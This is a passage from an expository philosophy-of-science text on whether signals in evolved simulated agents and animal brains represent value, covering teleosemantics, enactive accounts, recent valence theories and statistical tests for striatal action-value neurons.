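| Adds to current input | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Not in the simplest designs |

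Only the evaluator has both a consumer that uses it as a rating and a history of selection for that use. It fails the last requirement, but an agent could judge its present situation well from its present senses, so that requirement looks like a test for memory rather than value.

Even the evaluator can lose its status as a representation of value. Inborn skill can shield its ratings from selection, as happened with the ratings of carnivores in Ackley and Littman's simulation. The learning rule still uses those ratings, but selection no longer preserves them for that use. A theory based on selection must specify how recent the selection has to be, because that determines whether the later ratings are false evaluations of carnivores or no longer evaluations of them at all.

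### What the estimator would be about

Suppose $E$ represents something. If it represents closeness, its high output just after the last lamp jumped away was an error. If it represents the likelihood of soon reaching the lamp, as Rohde and Di Paolo's talk of optimism suggests, the output was arguably correct. The output was also correct if $E$ represents light on the left sensor but not on the right. But $E$ could then hardly ever be wrong, apart from its brief lag, so it would fail to be a representation for a different reason.

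The same problem comes up with real animals. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies, and its evolutionary history leaves it unclear whether the signal in its brain is about flies, food or small dark things. The light seeker's history is much clearer because the experimenters wrote it down as a formula, which compared $E$ with closeness and contained no term for likely success. If the history of selection determines the signal's content, the episode was an error, and Rohde and Di Paolo's preferred reading has no support in that history.

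If the consumer fixes the content, whether the high output after the jump is correct depends on a part that this agent lacks. Suppose the agent had a mechanism that starts a search whenever $E$ is low. That mechanism works properly as long as a high $E$ goes with a lamp that the agent has already located, so the high output would be correct. If the agent instead had a mechanism that opens a mouth to feed whenever $E$ is high, the lamp would need to be within reach, and the same output would be a mistake, even though the estimator and its inputs are identical in both cases.

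The relay neuron shows this with a real consumer. It triggers a left turn, which is useful when the lamp has moved out of the right sensor's field. So if the neuron's output represents anything, it represents that the lamp is out of that field, not that the agent is succeeding.

### From describing to evaluating

A signal can have a consumer and be capable of error yet represent only distance, not value. Millikan explains a related difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A grocery list can be an inventory of what is in a bag, so that any mismatch is an error in the list, or a shopping list, so that any mismatch is an error in what is in the bag. The inventory is descriptive and the shopping list is directive. A directive representation has the function of guiding its consumer to bring about what it represents.

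Millikan's main claim is that the simplest representations are both descriptive and directive. A hen's food call brings her chicks to the food, which makes it directive, roughly "come here and eat". It helps the chicks only if there is food where she calls, so it is also descriptive, roughly "here's food". The chicks act on the call directly, without first combining a belief about food with a desire to eat. Millikan names these signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and thinks they are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives.

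Describing and directing together still don't amount to evaluating. The hen's call leads to one particular action, as did the teaching signals in Nolfi and Parisi's networks, whereas a rating leaves the agent to find out which moves raise it. The difference lies in the consumer, as a change of sign in the learning rule for Edelman's simulated brains shows:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = +\eta\, v(t)\, e_{ij}(t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\, v(t)\, e_{ij}(t)$$

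If $v$ rises as the hand nears an object, the first rule strengthens whatever brought the hand closer, and the second weakens it. The signal carries the same information about distance in both cases, but nearness is good for the first learner and bad for the second. So nobody can tell from a recording of $v$ alone whether it is a value signal, or which end of its range is good.

Ward's criterion for directive representations helps separate such signals from mere causes. A state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour is a "trigger". For example, the firing of a spinal motor neuron makes a muscle more likely to contract but doesn't represent a command to contract. A directive representation must be able to bring about the same outcome through different behaviours, as activity in the premotor cortex can lead to a successful grasp with different fingers or from different starting positions.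 The relay neuron is a trigger by this criterion.

The frozen estimator does surprisingly well on the same test. When it directed evolution, any behaviour that kept the lamp on the left and out of the right sensor's field would have succeeded, whether the agent drove in a tight circle or a wide one. If the selection procedure counts as part of the system, $E$ was arguably a directive representation of that goal. But nobody wanted the goal, and achieving it did not benefit the agent.

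A representation of value needs a standard by which its ratings can be mistaken. For evolved evaluators, past selection can supply that standard, so that a rating is mistaken if learning from it tends to reduce the agent's number of offspring. By that standard, Kanagawa and Doya's agents were wrong to find poison rewarding, though the mistake did them little harm. On the enactive account, value instead depends on what sustains the agent itself.

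Millikan's two-sided signals both describe and direct, but having both sides may not be enough to mark a signal as representing primitive value. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are two-sided and the core of teleosemantics is right, then all representations must be two-sided. If so, finding both sides in a signal can't show that it evaluates anything. Words such as "rude" describe an action and induce an attitude towards it, and Millikan thinks that describing and directing probably don't fully capture that attitude.

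### When a signal is a prediction

If $E$ represents likely success, it is a prediction, and "prediction" needs as much care as "value". On the usual path, $E$ rises to 0.5 well before the agent reaches the lamp, so an observer can use it to forecast the arrival. An observer can also forecast a storm from a falling barometer, although nothing inside the barometer anticipates one. Unlike a temporal-difference learner, which compares its estimates with what happens next, the agent never compares $E$ with later events.

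A low error doesn't show that an agent's signal represents value either. In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) compared two estimates of the discounted sum of future values of a signal that switches on and off. One estimate rose before the signal did. The other repeated the signal's previous value, so it always changed after the signal did, yet its error was lower.

Kearney and colleagues then built a version of this in Minecraft, where an agent in a walled pen had to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One predictor used the visual input. Another received only a constant input, so it could only track recent touch. The second scored better on their error measure over 250,000 steps. But it registered a wall only when the agent was already touching one, and further predictions built on it, about what lay to the left and right, were badly wrong.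 They conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a prediction is useful.

Behaviour can be just as misleading. According to the standard explanation, people can't tickle themselves because the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and subtracts them. Garner and Egbert built a robot that had to find a light even though half of each sensor's input came from the motor on the same side. A network controlling the robot could have predicted this interference and subtracted it, because the interference was added to the light's effect and the controller had access to the motor outputs.

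None of the evolved controllers Garner and Egbert analysed worked that way. In one condition, a motor interfered only when its output, which ran from −1 to 1, went beyond 0.5 in either direction. The left motor's output had ranged from −0.96 to 0.10 in the robot's ancestors, but stayed between −0.42 and −0.32 in the evolved robot. This made the robot slower but kept its left sensor clear. In another condition, the interference grew with the square of the motor's output, so the robot couldn't avoid it. The robot kept the left motor's output low and timed bursts of the right motor to coincide with light on the right sensor, where the interference strengthened the response. It had come to depend on the interference, and reached the light from only 2 of 12 starting arrangements when they removed it.

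In a third condition, the interference oscillated continually, changing much faster than the light did. The robot's sensor neurons used this difference in speed, again without a forecast.

These robots don't show that brains avoid prediction. Evolution started from controllers that could already find a light when there was no interference, and adjusting their movements may have been easier than evolving a predictor. Garner and Egbert also grant that the problem wasn't representation-hungry. They regard it as their main result that a task that seems to call for an internal model may not need one once the agent can move. An observer who saw only that the robot coped with its own interference might well have credited it with predictions it didn't make.

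### The case against internal representations

The roboticist Inman Harvey, in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, argues that a representation always involves four things: "P is used by Q to represent R to S". Words and hand signals meet this condition because a community uses them. A network contains only nodes, connections and activity. An observer can divide it into modules and treat the activity passing between them as messages, but there are usually many ways to divide it, so who represents what to whom depends on the observer's choice.

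Harvey would therefore object to calling the light seeker's neuron an "estimator". He warns against labelling an infrared sensor's output "distance-to-wall", because the voltage also depends on the ambient light and the wall's material. The neuron's output depends on the direction of the lamp, and the name "estimator" suggests a role that the neuron doesn't have in the circuit.

Garner and Egbert describe a robot built by Beer and Williams (2015) that had to remember a cue and compare it with a later one. The robot evolved to let the first cue affect where it moved, so its position stored the information, whereas an engineer would probably have stored it in the network. The robot's neurons retained the information only when the experimenters prevented it from moving during the first cue. In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) make the more general claim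 that cognition is a relation between an agent and its environment, and has no more of a location than the relation of being to the right of something.

This describes the light seeker well, but it is much weaker as an argument against all internal representations. Harvey presents evolved robots as existence proofs, and showing that one task needs no representation gives little evidence about other tasks. Beer and Williams's own robot retained the cue internally when it couldn't use its position.

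Some ways of dividing a network are less arbitrary than others. Harvey considers the rule that a module should have many connections inside it and few to the outside, and objects that the usual division into layers doesn't satisfy it. But the division between the evaluation and action networks in Ackley and Littman's creatures does, since a single number passes from the evaluation network to the rule that changes the action network. We can test whether this number works as a rating by swapping only the evaluation networks of two creatures and seeing whether each learns to pursue what the other used to pursue. The same swap between two light seekers with idle estimators would not change what either one does.

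## The enactive view that value belongs to the whole agent

Past selection is one possible standard for whether an evaluator is right or wrong, and the agent's present way of staying alive is another. The second standard comes from the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that treats perceiving and thinking as things a living body does in its surroundings. Its supporters distrust explanations in which one part of a brain judges for the rest. For Di Paolo and colleagues, the value of a situation is how far it helps or threatens the continuation of a "self-sustaining and precarious process that generates an identity".

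Their main example of such a process is metabolism. A living cell turns the material it takes in into the molecules that keep its chemistry going, including the membrane that holds it together. Each process in this network depends on others in it, which makes the cell autonomous in their sense. The cell is also precarious because, unlike a stone, it lasts only as long as it keeps working, and it falls apart without fuel. So sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, whether or not anything inside the bacterium registers them.

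Sense-making, the enactive term for evaluating encounters by their consequences for one's own continued existence, requires more than withstanding disturbances. A cell must also detect that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and act to prevent it. Some bacteria adjust their internal chemistry, while others swim towards sugar. Di Paolo and colleagues count this swimming as the simplest form of agency. A swimming bacterium can also be deceived, because it will follow a trail of saccharin as it would a trail of sugar.

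### Could a mutation make poison good?

The definition competes with the idea that evolution builds values into animals as fixed internal standards. Di Paolo and colleagues object that if a structure specified by the genes were solely responsible for an organism's values, a mutation that altered the structure could give poison positive value. Poison would then be as good for the mutant as food was for its ancestors, even though eating it would kill the mutant. They find this absurd. They argue that a mutation could make poison good only by changing the organism so that it thrives on the substance, which would then be food for that organism.

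Enactivists are right that no part of an organism can make something good for it by rating it highly. But this refutes only the view that an internal evaluator's rating creates the value. If the evaluator only estimates what is good for the organism, then the mutant's evaluator is wrong to rate poison highly, and the mutant dies as a result. The bacterium that follows saccharin makes a milder version of the same mistake. The argument is therefore compatible with internal evaluators, which can be judged by how accurately they estimate what is good for the whole organism.

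A standard set by the agent's own metabolism can conflict with one set by selection. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die, so their urge to swim upstream is correct by the standard of selection but disastrous by the metabolic one. The reverse holds for a patient who now needs a drug to stay alive, since taking it meets the metabolic standard although nothing in the patient's ancestry favoured taking it.

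Di Paolo and colleagues have a possible answer to the salmon case, because they don't think all value derives from metabolism. Other self-sustaining processes may generate their own values, and these can conflict. For example, the body of someone who has deliberately taken an overdose of sleeping pills still fights to live. Smoking matters to a smoker, though it doesn't serve survival as breathing does. They admit they don't know how such values combine in a single self, or whether value could exist without a living body. The second question bears directly on their best-known example, which is a simulation and so has no living body.

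### An agent that restores its own stability

In 2000 Di Paolo evolved a light-seeking agent that Di Paolo and colleagues present as a first step towards a model of sense-making. Like the 2006 agent, it moves around a plane, approaching a series of lamps. But its connections can change during its lifetime, and no part of it rates how well it is doing.

Each neuron has a target range for its activity. While the activity is inside the range, the neuron leaves its connections alone. When the activity goes outside, the connections start to change, and they continue to change until it returns. In simplified form,

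$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, p(z_i)\, z_i z_j$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the activities of the two neurons that the connection joins, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $p(z_i)$ is zero whenever $z_i$ is within its range. The factor $p$ has the same place here as the value signal in the rule for Edelman's simulated brains, but it depends only on one neuron's own activity and doesn't refer to lamps.

Di Paolo evolved the agents both to approach the lamps and to keep their neurons' activity within target ranges. This favoured networks whose activity was stable as long as the agent was approaching the light. He then swapped the left and right sensors of an evolved agent, a change that neither it nor its ancestors had experienced. At first the agent moved away from the lamps, its neurons left their target ranges, and its connections began to change. Over time it went back to approaching the lamps,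 even though its sensors were still swapped. The agent of 2006 couldn't have recovered this way, because its connections were fixed.

Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) say in *Toward Spinozist Robotics* that recovery is very likely but not guaranteed. The rule stops changing the connections once the neurons are back in range, so a network could settle into a stable state in which the agent ignores light.

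Di Paolo and colleagues conclude that light has positive value for this agent. They regard its internal stability as a minimal self-sustaining identity. Evolution has tied that stability to light seeking, so losing the ability to find light threatens the identity. The changes that follow tend to preserve the identity. On their account, the value of light arises from the rule for changing connections, the body and the lamps together, so it can't be located in the rule.

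### Whose survival is at stake?

The obvious objection is that nothing happens to the agent if it fails. A bacterium that can't find sugar dies, but if these neurons stay out of range forever, the simulation carries on and the connections keep changing. The "survival" is a condition the experimenter wrote into the model. Few people would say that warmth is good for a thermostat, although a thermostat also keeps a variable within a range that somebody chose.

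It is also hard to say what the agent preserves. Iizuka and Di Paolo describe an agent as in tension when its state causes its own organisation to change, and as satisfied when the organisation stays the same. But the agent recovers from the sensor swap by acquiring a new set of connections. Its activity returns to the permitted range, but its old organisation is lost.

The poison argument makes matters worse. Suppose Di Paolo had selected for avoiding lamps while keeping the neurons in range. By the same reasoning, darkness would have positive value for the resulting agent, although light would still do nothing to its body. A change in the network would have reversed the value of light, which the poison argument rules out for living things. Di Paolo and colleagues could reply that the dark-seeking agent is organised differently, like a mutant that thrives on poison. But a mutant that merely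 seeks poison is also organised differently, and it dies while the other mutant lives. There is no such difference between the light-seeking and dark-seeking agents.

Iizuka and Di Paolo extended the design by giving an agent two kinds of lamp and two separate stable regions of neural activity, one for approaching each kind. The evolved agent approached one kind of lamp for a while, then switched to the other. They argue that its preference has no location in the network, because the preference both constrains the agent's behaviour and is shaped by it. The model shows that a preference can work this way without a motivation module, but not that preferences in animals do. The modellers also chose where to put the two stable regions, and they describe that choice as arbitrary apart from considerations of symmetry.

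Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, acknowledge the deeper problem that even in homeostatic models the experimenter specifies what counts as the agent for the evolutionary algorithm. They therefore looked for a system that nobody had marked out in advance. They took an existing model in which two identical three-neuron controllers each move a body along a line. Each body has one sensor, which is on when the two bodies overlap. Evolution had selected pairs for making contact as far as possible from where they started. The bodies face opposite ways, so a rule such as "always go left" would send them in opposite directions.

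The evolved pairs found each other and travelled together, swaying back and forth. When Froese and Di Paolo replaced one partner with a recording of its own movements from a successful trial, the other could not stay with it, and the two soon headed in opposite directions. The joint movement therefore existed only while each partner responded to the other, which makes the pair look rather like a self-sustaining whole.

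They nevertheless concluded that the model failed. The pair's activity creates the swaying but not the networks. The model contains nothing else for the pair to interact with, and it isn't clear that travelling along the line helps keep the pair in existence. They thought a richer environment might fix some of this. But if a model built to find self-constitution falls short of it, the claim that light is good for the agent of 2000 is at best an analogy with life.

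### A part that carries value for the whole

One can accept that value depends on the whole organism and still think that one of its parts carries value. The heart's pumping has a function only because the animal needs its blood to circulate, yet the function belongs to the heart. Barandiaran (2004), in *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems*, a thesis that Di Paolo supervised, defines function as a contribution to a system's self-maintenance, so the standard depends on how the system works now rather than on its ancestry. Barandiaran points out that an organism has to exist as a self-maintaining system before selection can act on it.

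Barandiaran evolved simulated agents that foraged for food, which could be profitable or poisonous, so an agent that always ate or always abstained would do badly in some conditions. Their neurons had the same kind of stabilising plasticity as the light-seeking agent from 2000. Analysis showed that the agents' connections changed when an encounter affected their viability, and that these changes determined their later behaviour. The model partly addresses the objection about survival, because food affects variables that the agent has to keep within limits, although the experimenter still chose those limits.

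Di Paolo and colleagues present stabilising plasticity as an alternative to value systems, whereas Barandiaran proposes it as a "general purpose value system". Both descriptions fit the same mechanism. No single neuron rates the agent's situation, but the factor $p$ in each neuron determines which connections last, and evolution has shaped this selection to serve the agent's viability. A researcher can apparently identify, alter and test a mechanism even when it is spread over a whole network.

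Di Paolo and colleagues compare locating evaluation in a particular structure to saying that a car's speed is in the gas pedal. The speedometer is a better comparison, because it indicates speed without containing it, can be inaccurate, and has a definite location. Its accuracy also depends on the rest of the car. If the car is fitted with larger wheels, the speedometer will read too low although the instrument itself hasn't changed, which is an example of semantic drift. Di Paolo and colleagues grant that specific structures may play a fundamental role in appraising value. If so, the disagreement is mostly about how such a structure could stay reliable as the rest of the body changes.

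Di Paolo and colleagues doubt that a built-in value mechanism could give meaning to a new kind of sensation. They cite experiments by Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues in which blind people learned to perceive visually through a camera that turned images into patterns of touch on the skin, and they ask what inherited mechanism could have given tickling the meaning of light. No mechanism could have done so in advance, but an inherited one can guide people as they learn what a new sensation indicates, as the fixed response to taste guided learning in the robot Darwin V.

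### Valence that depends on staying alive

The same dispute has reappeared in recent work on valence, the good or bad character of a state, especially of a felt one. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, gives an account close to the enactive one, but with a definite place for local signals. It starts from how responsive a system is, meaning how much its actions, including the firing of its neurons, would change if its own parameters changed slightly. A matrix $\mathbf{J}$, called a Jacobian, contains these sensitivities, and $\lambda = \log\|\mathbf{J}\|$ measures their overall size. At death nothing responds any more, and $\lambda$ falls to minus infinity. Valence is then

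$$v = \left\langle \frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial \mathbf{u}},\; \frac{d\mathbf{u}}{dt} \right\rangle$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ stands for the system's internal signals about its own condition, such as hunger or the activity of pain receptors. The formula measures how fast these signals are moving the system away from death (positive) or towards it (negative).

In the simplest version of Balduzzi's model, responsiveness is proportional to $E/(E + E_0)$, where $E$ is now an energy reserve and $E_0$ is a constant. Suppose $E_0$ is 1 and a meal adds 0.5 to the reserve. The meal raises $\lambda$ by about 0.41 if the reserve was 0.5, but by only 0.02 if it was 4. Balduzzi offers this difference as an explanation of why food tastes better to a hungry person.

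Changes that bypass the internal signals are not felt. General anaesthesia drastically reduces responsiveness without feeling terrible, which Balduzzi explains by saying that the drug acts directly and silences the signals. Balduzzi's model can change the body's reserve and the signal that reports it separately. When Balduzzi cut off the simulated body's food supply and blocked the signal, the reserve ran down exactly as it did with the signal intact, but valence stayed at zero. Driving the signal artificially produced hunger in a body whose reserve was not depleted. As Balduzzi acknowledges, these results follow from the definitions, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it.

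On this account, a local signal is necessary for feeling, but it counts only inside a system that runs down unless it acts to sustain itself. Balduzzi therefore excludes language models, and also computer simulations of self-sustaining bodies, because the computer gets its power from outside. This would also exclude every agent discussed so far.

Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, also ties valence to persistence but defines it as a computation rather than a feeling. The system evaluates things as favourable or unfavourable to its own persistence, which Page thinks is one of six operations any adaptive system must perform. An amoeba would qualify, and so could a machine if its builders gave it all six operations and put it in conditions where it had to adapt to persist.

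### Valence as a learning signal

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, drops the requirement of staying alive. Berg claims that valence is identical to goal-relative prediction error, the signed difference between how things went and how the system expected them to go, as in the temporal-difference error $\delta$. A learner needs the sign because it can't work out which way to change from the size of an error alone. Berg argues that this signed evaluation has the same structure as a good or bad feeling and plays the same causal role, and concludes that the best explanation is that they are one thing, as heat turned out to be molecular motion.

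The thesis implies that feeling is very common. Even a simple reinforcement-learning program would have a minimal form of it, though it has no body and doesn't have to sustain itself. A thermostat would not, because it evaluates without learning, and neither would a trained system whose policy no longer changes. Berg allows that language models may learn within a conversation, and if they do, they might feel something even after training has ended.

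Berg's best evidence comes from people. In one experiment, the painkiller dose and the heat applied to the skin stayed constant, but the drug's benefit doubled when participants had positive expectations and disappeared when the same participants had negative ones. This result fits Berg's thesis, but it fits equally well with the view that evaluation causes feeling in human brains, which would imply nothing about a short program. The comparison with heat doesn't settle which view is right, because physicists could derive what heat does from the motion of molecules, but nobody has derived a feeling from a signed number.

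One of Berg's own cases is also a problem for the thesis. Berg writes that an agent that expects a large penalty and receives it feels bad, although its prediction error is minimal. If valence were simply $\delta$, the agent would feel almost nothing. Berg answers that a goal is still being thwarted, but this seems to bring in a second quantity, how far the agent is from what it wants. That quantity is closer to a progress signal than to a learning signal.

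The two kinds of account differ on an animal that is starving in a place it knows well. Balduzzi's formula gives the animal strongly negative valence as long as its hunger signals keep changing. On Berg's account, it is unclear why the animal would feel much, since it has nothing left to learn there and its decline is predictable.

### Evaluative signals as evidence of consciousness

Some researchers have to assess real systems before this question is settled. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combine 13 competing perspectives on consciousness, which they call stances. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 observable properties. These estimates raise or lower the probability that the system has each of 20 broader features, and each stance weights these features differently.

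Only the "simple valence" stance treats the feature "evaluative cognition", the capacity to judge things as better or worse, as relevant to consciousness. On that stance, having this capacity is strong evidence of consciousness and lacking it is strong evidence against. The ability to learn also counts strongly in favour. The indicators of evaluative cognition include training by reinforcement learning, the ability to quickly revise what the system values, and a "hedonic-cognitive interface", in which positively or negatively weighted representations come between perception and decision. Another indicator is whether a probe of the system's internal activity can reveal which goal it is pursuing.

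Such signs can mislead. Shiller and colleagues mention the gaming problem, in which designers make a system seem to have feelings when it has none. The simple valence stance takes apparent signs at face value by design, and the other stances counterbalance it. Across all the stances, the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and it was much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The evidence strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. The 2024 models are now well out of date, so the result matters mainly as a demonstration of the method.

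The minimal agents show a problem with the indicators. In some of Rohde and Di Paolo's networks, the estimator passed the right-hand sensor's reading to a wheel. An expert who knew only that this neuron tracked success and lay between sensing and steering might well credit the agent with a hedonic-cognitive interface. To judge this correctly, the expert would first have to know whether the neuron's activity was a rating. Shiller and colleagues recognise that some of their indicators depend on such judgements.

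### What an idle signal would show

None of these accounts would treat the original estimator, which has no outgoing connections, as evidence of feeling. For Di Paolo and colleagues, a lamp that neither sustains nor harms the agent has no value for the signal to track. Giving the agent a battery that the lamp recharged would bring the agent closer to having something at stake, but the estimator would still do nothing to keep the agent going, so it would have no function by Barandiaran's definition. Balduzzi would require the signal to carry information about something the agent needs and to change how the rest of the agent responds. Berg would class the estimator with the thermostat, as evaluation without learning. The estimator would also fail most of the value indicators in the Digital Consciousness Model, including the hedonic-cognitive interface.

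The accounts have different implications once the signal guides learning. Suppose the estimator stayed fixed and the agent learned during its lifetime to raise the estimator's output, until the agent was driving in a wide circle far from the lamp. If a high output counts as the agent's goal, Berg's thesis implies that the agent felt good each time the output rose more than it expected. Balduzzi's thesis implies that the agent felt nothing, because it had no reserve to run down and no body to lose. On the enactive view, circling far from the lamp was neither better nor worse for the agent than being near it.

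## Telling value signals from correlates in brains

A neuroscientist who finds activity in a monkey's brain that rises with success has no complete wiring diagram to consult, and has to rely on experiments instead. There are five main kinds of test, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. *Correlation.* Record the activity and check whether it goes up and down with some measure of value.
2. *Correlation with controls.* Check that the match isn't due to slow drift, or to something else that accompanies value, such as attention or the coming choice.
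3. *Removal.* Silence the neurons and see whether behaviour changes.
4. *Stimulation.* Drive the neurons artificially and see whether behaviour changes as it would if something had become more valuable.
5. *Changed coupling.* Change how the animal's movements affect what it senses, and see whether the activity still tracks value.

The table shows the expected results for two of the evolved light seekers, one with an idle estimator and one whose estimator relayed the right sensor's reading to a wheel.

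| Test | Idle estimator | Relay neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Tracks success | Tracks success |
| Correlation, controlling for drift | Still tracks success | Still tracks success |
| Removal | No change | Light seeking fails |
| Stimulation | No change | Agent turns left |
| Changed coupling, such as driving in a wide circle | Stops tracking success | Stops tracking success |

Controlling for drift wouldn't show that either neuron merely correlates with value, because both do respond to the lamps. Controlling for the sensor readings would, because the estimator adds almost nothing once those readings are accounted for, but an experimenter would have to think of including them.

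Stimulating the relay neuron would tend to send an agent choosing between two lamps to the one on its left. An experimenter who always put the same lamp on the left might wrongly conclude that the neuron's activity made that lamp more valuable. Swapping the lamps would reveal the mistake, because the stimulation would still tend to send the agent left.

### When slow drift looks like value

Much of the evidence for value signals in brains comes from correlation, and even that can be hard to establish. The best-studied case concerns the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Many researchers believe that some of its neurons encode action values, meaning the reward an animal expects from each action open to it. An animal choosing between left and right would have one value for each, and would update the value of whichever action $i$ it had just taken:

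$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,(R - Q_i)$$

where $R$ is the reward it received and $\alpha$ is its learning rate. Researchers estimate these values from an animal's choices and rewards, then test whether a neuron's firing follows them. They usually call it an action-value neuron if its firing is significantly related to exactly one of the two values. By this method, several studies found that 10 to 40 per cent of striatal neurons were action-value neurons.

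Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that the neurons reported to represent action values in the striatum could be false positives. Action values change slowly as an animal learns, and a neuron's firing rate also drifts slowly, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the task. Two slowly changing series often correlate even when they are unrelated.

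A small example shows how easily this happens. Suppose an action is worth 0.1 for ten trials and 0.9 for the next ten. A neuron unconnected with the task starts at 5 spikes per trial, and after every five trials its rate moves up or down by one, at random. It makes three moves in 20 trials, so it has eight equally likely histories. Four of them start with a move up:

| Moves | Spikes per trial, in groups of five trials | Correlation $r$ with value | $t$ |
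|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up, up | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.89 | 8.5 |
| Up, up, down | 5, 6, 7, 6 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
| Up, down, up | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Up, down, down | 5, 6, 5, 4 | −0.71 | −4.2 |

The other four are mirror images, with the signs reversed. The last column is the usual test statistic for $n$ trials,

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and with 20 trials, any $t$ beyond about 2.1 in either direction counts as significant at the 5 per cent level. Six of the eight histories pass, although the neuron has nothing to do with value. The test goes wrong because it treats the 20 trials as independent observations, when the neuron moved only three times and the value changed only once. Doubling the number of trials at each level would make matters worse, since it would raise $t$ to 6.2 for a correlation of 0.71 without adding any new information.

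Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed the same effect on a realistic scale. They simulated an animal learning a two-choice task over about 174 trials, along with 20,000 neurons whose firing rates wandered at random. The standard analysis classified 42 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons, although the expected false-positive rate was just under 10 per cent. It also classified 42 per cent of the simulated neurons that did encode an action value this way, so in this setting it could not distinguish the two kinds.

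They then applied the analysis to real recordings, using action values from simulated sessions that the recorded neurons could not have represented. In the motor cortex of a monkey doing an unrelated task, 36 per cent of 89 neurons passed. So did 23 per cent of recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43 per cent of neurons in and near the rat striatum.

Some earlier researchers had tried to correct for this problem, for example by including a neuron's recent firing in the analysis or discarding neurons that visibly drifted. According to Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, these corrections helped but still identified too many unrelated neurons as encoding action values. They proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from many other sessions. If a neuron encodes an action value, its activity should match the values from its own session better than those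 from nearly all the others. The steadily rising neuron in the example would fail this test because it would match any session in which the value rose.

In their simulations, this test classified unrelated neurons as action-value neurons only at the rate expected by chance, but it also found fewer of the real ones, 29 per cent instead of 42. When they applied it to the striatal recordings with the animals' actual choices, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32 per cent to 3.6 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance.

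### Value or choice?

Even a correlation that isn't due to drift may be with the wrong variable. An animal can learn to choose well without estimating how much reward each action brings. One of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulated learners has only a single number, $W$, for how strongly it leans towards action 1:

$$\Pr(\text{action 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-W}} \qquad\qquad \Delta W = \alpha\,(2R-1)\,(a - \Pr(\text{action 1}))$$

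Here $a$ is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 if it chose action 2, and $R$ is 1 if it was rewarded and 0 if not. If $W$ starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.17, $W$ rises by 0.085 whether the learner chooses action 1 and is rewarded or chooses action 2 and gets nothing. The learner therefore can't distinguish "action 1 is good" from "action 2 is bad", and has no separate value for either action.

Yet when they simulated neurons that encoded this learner's probability of choosing action 1, the standard analysis labelled 38 per cent of them action-value neurons. This probability rises with one estimated value and falls with the other, so a perfect test would find both relationships. When neurons are noisy, the analysis often finds only one, and researchers then wrongly treat the lack of a significant correlation with the other value as evidence that there is none. Adding the actual choice to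 the analysis, a common precaution, reduced the figure only to 36 per cent.

They suggest a better test, based on the sum and the difference of the two action values. In their task, the reward probabilities for the two actions were (0.1, 0.5), (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9) or (0.5, 0.1). A neuron that encodes the choice should respond alike to (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1), because action 1 is better by 0.4 in both cases. A neuron that encodes the value of action 1 should respond differently, because that value drops from 0.9 to 0.5. So an action-value neuron should follow both the sum and the difference, while a choice neuron should follow only the difference. The four conditions came in random order, which also removes the effect of drift. With this design, 32 per cent of simulated action-value neurons passed the test, compared with only 5 per cent of choice neurons.

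Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein concluded that every study they had found was open to at least one of the two problems. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown that the striatum has action values, not that it lacks them. They also acknowledged that no analysis can rule out every alternative. Their own test assumes that neurons encode some simple combination of the two values, and a brain might use a ratio instead.

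### Which signals survived

Several of the criticised studies came from one group of laboratories, whose researchers replied by reanalysing their data. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) applied four corrected tests to recordings of 2,613 neurons in eight brain areas, from rats choosing between the two arms of a maze. One test was the comparison with other sessions, and another compared each neuron with simulated sessions in which a learning model made the choices. The other two scrambled the timing of a neuron's slow and fast fluctuations but kept their strength, to see how often a neuron whose activity changed just as slowly would match the action values by chance.

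In three of the tests, every area except the dorsolateral striatum (the upper outer part of the striatum), seven of the eight in all, had more action-value neurons than chance would produce. Fewer areas passed the fourth test, a stricter comparison with other sessions, but those that did included the orbitofrontal cortex, the hippocampus and other parts of the striatum. Signals for the value of the action the rat had just chosen, measured around the time it learned the outcome, passed all four tests in every area.

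Shin and colleagues argue that the comparison with other sessions is too strict for their task. The better side always switched from one block of trials to the next, so the action values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. The activity of a real action-value neuron would therefore also correlate with action values from many sessions in which it wasn't recorded.

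This is a good reply to the claim that drift explains everything, but it doesn't show that the original percentages were right. With 782 neurons from the orbitofrontal cortex, classifying about 6.5 per cent as action-value neurons would be significantly above the 5 per cent expected by chance. Passing such a test therefore shows that an area has some action-value neurons, but they may be few.

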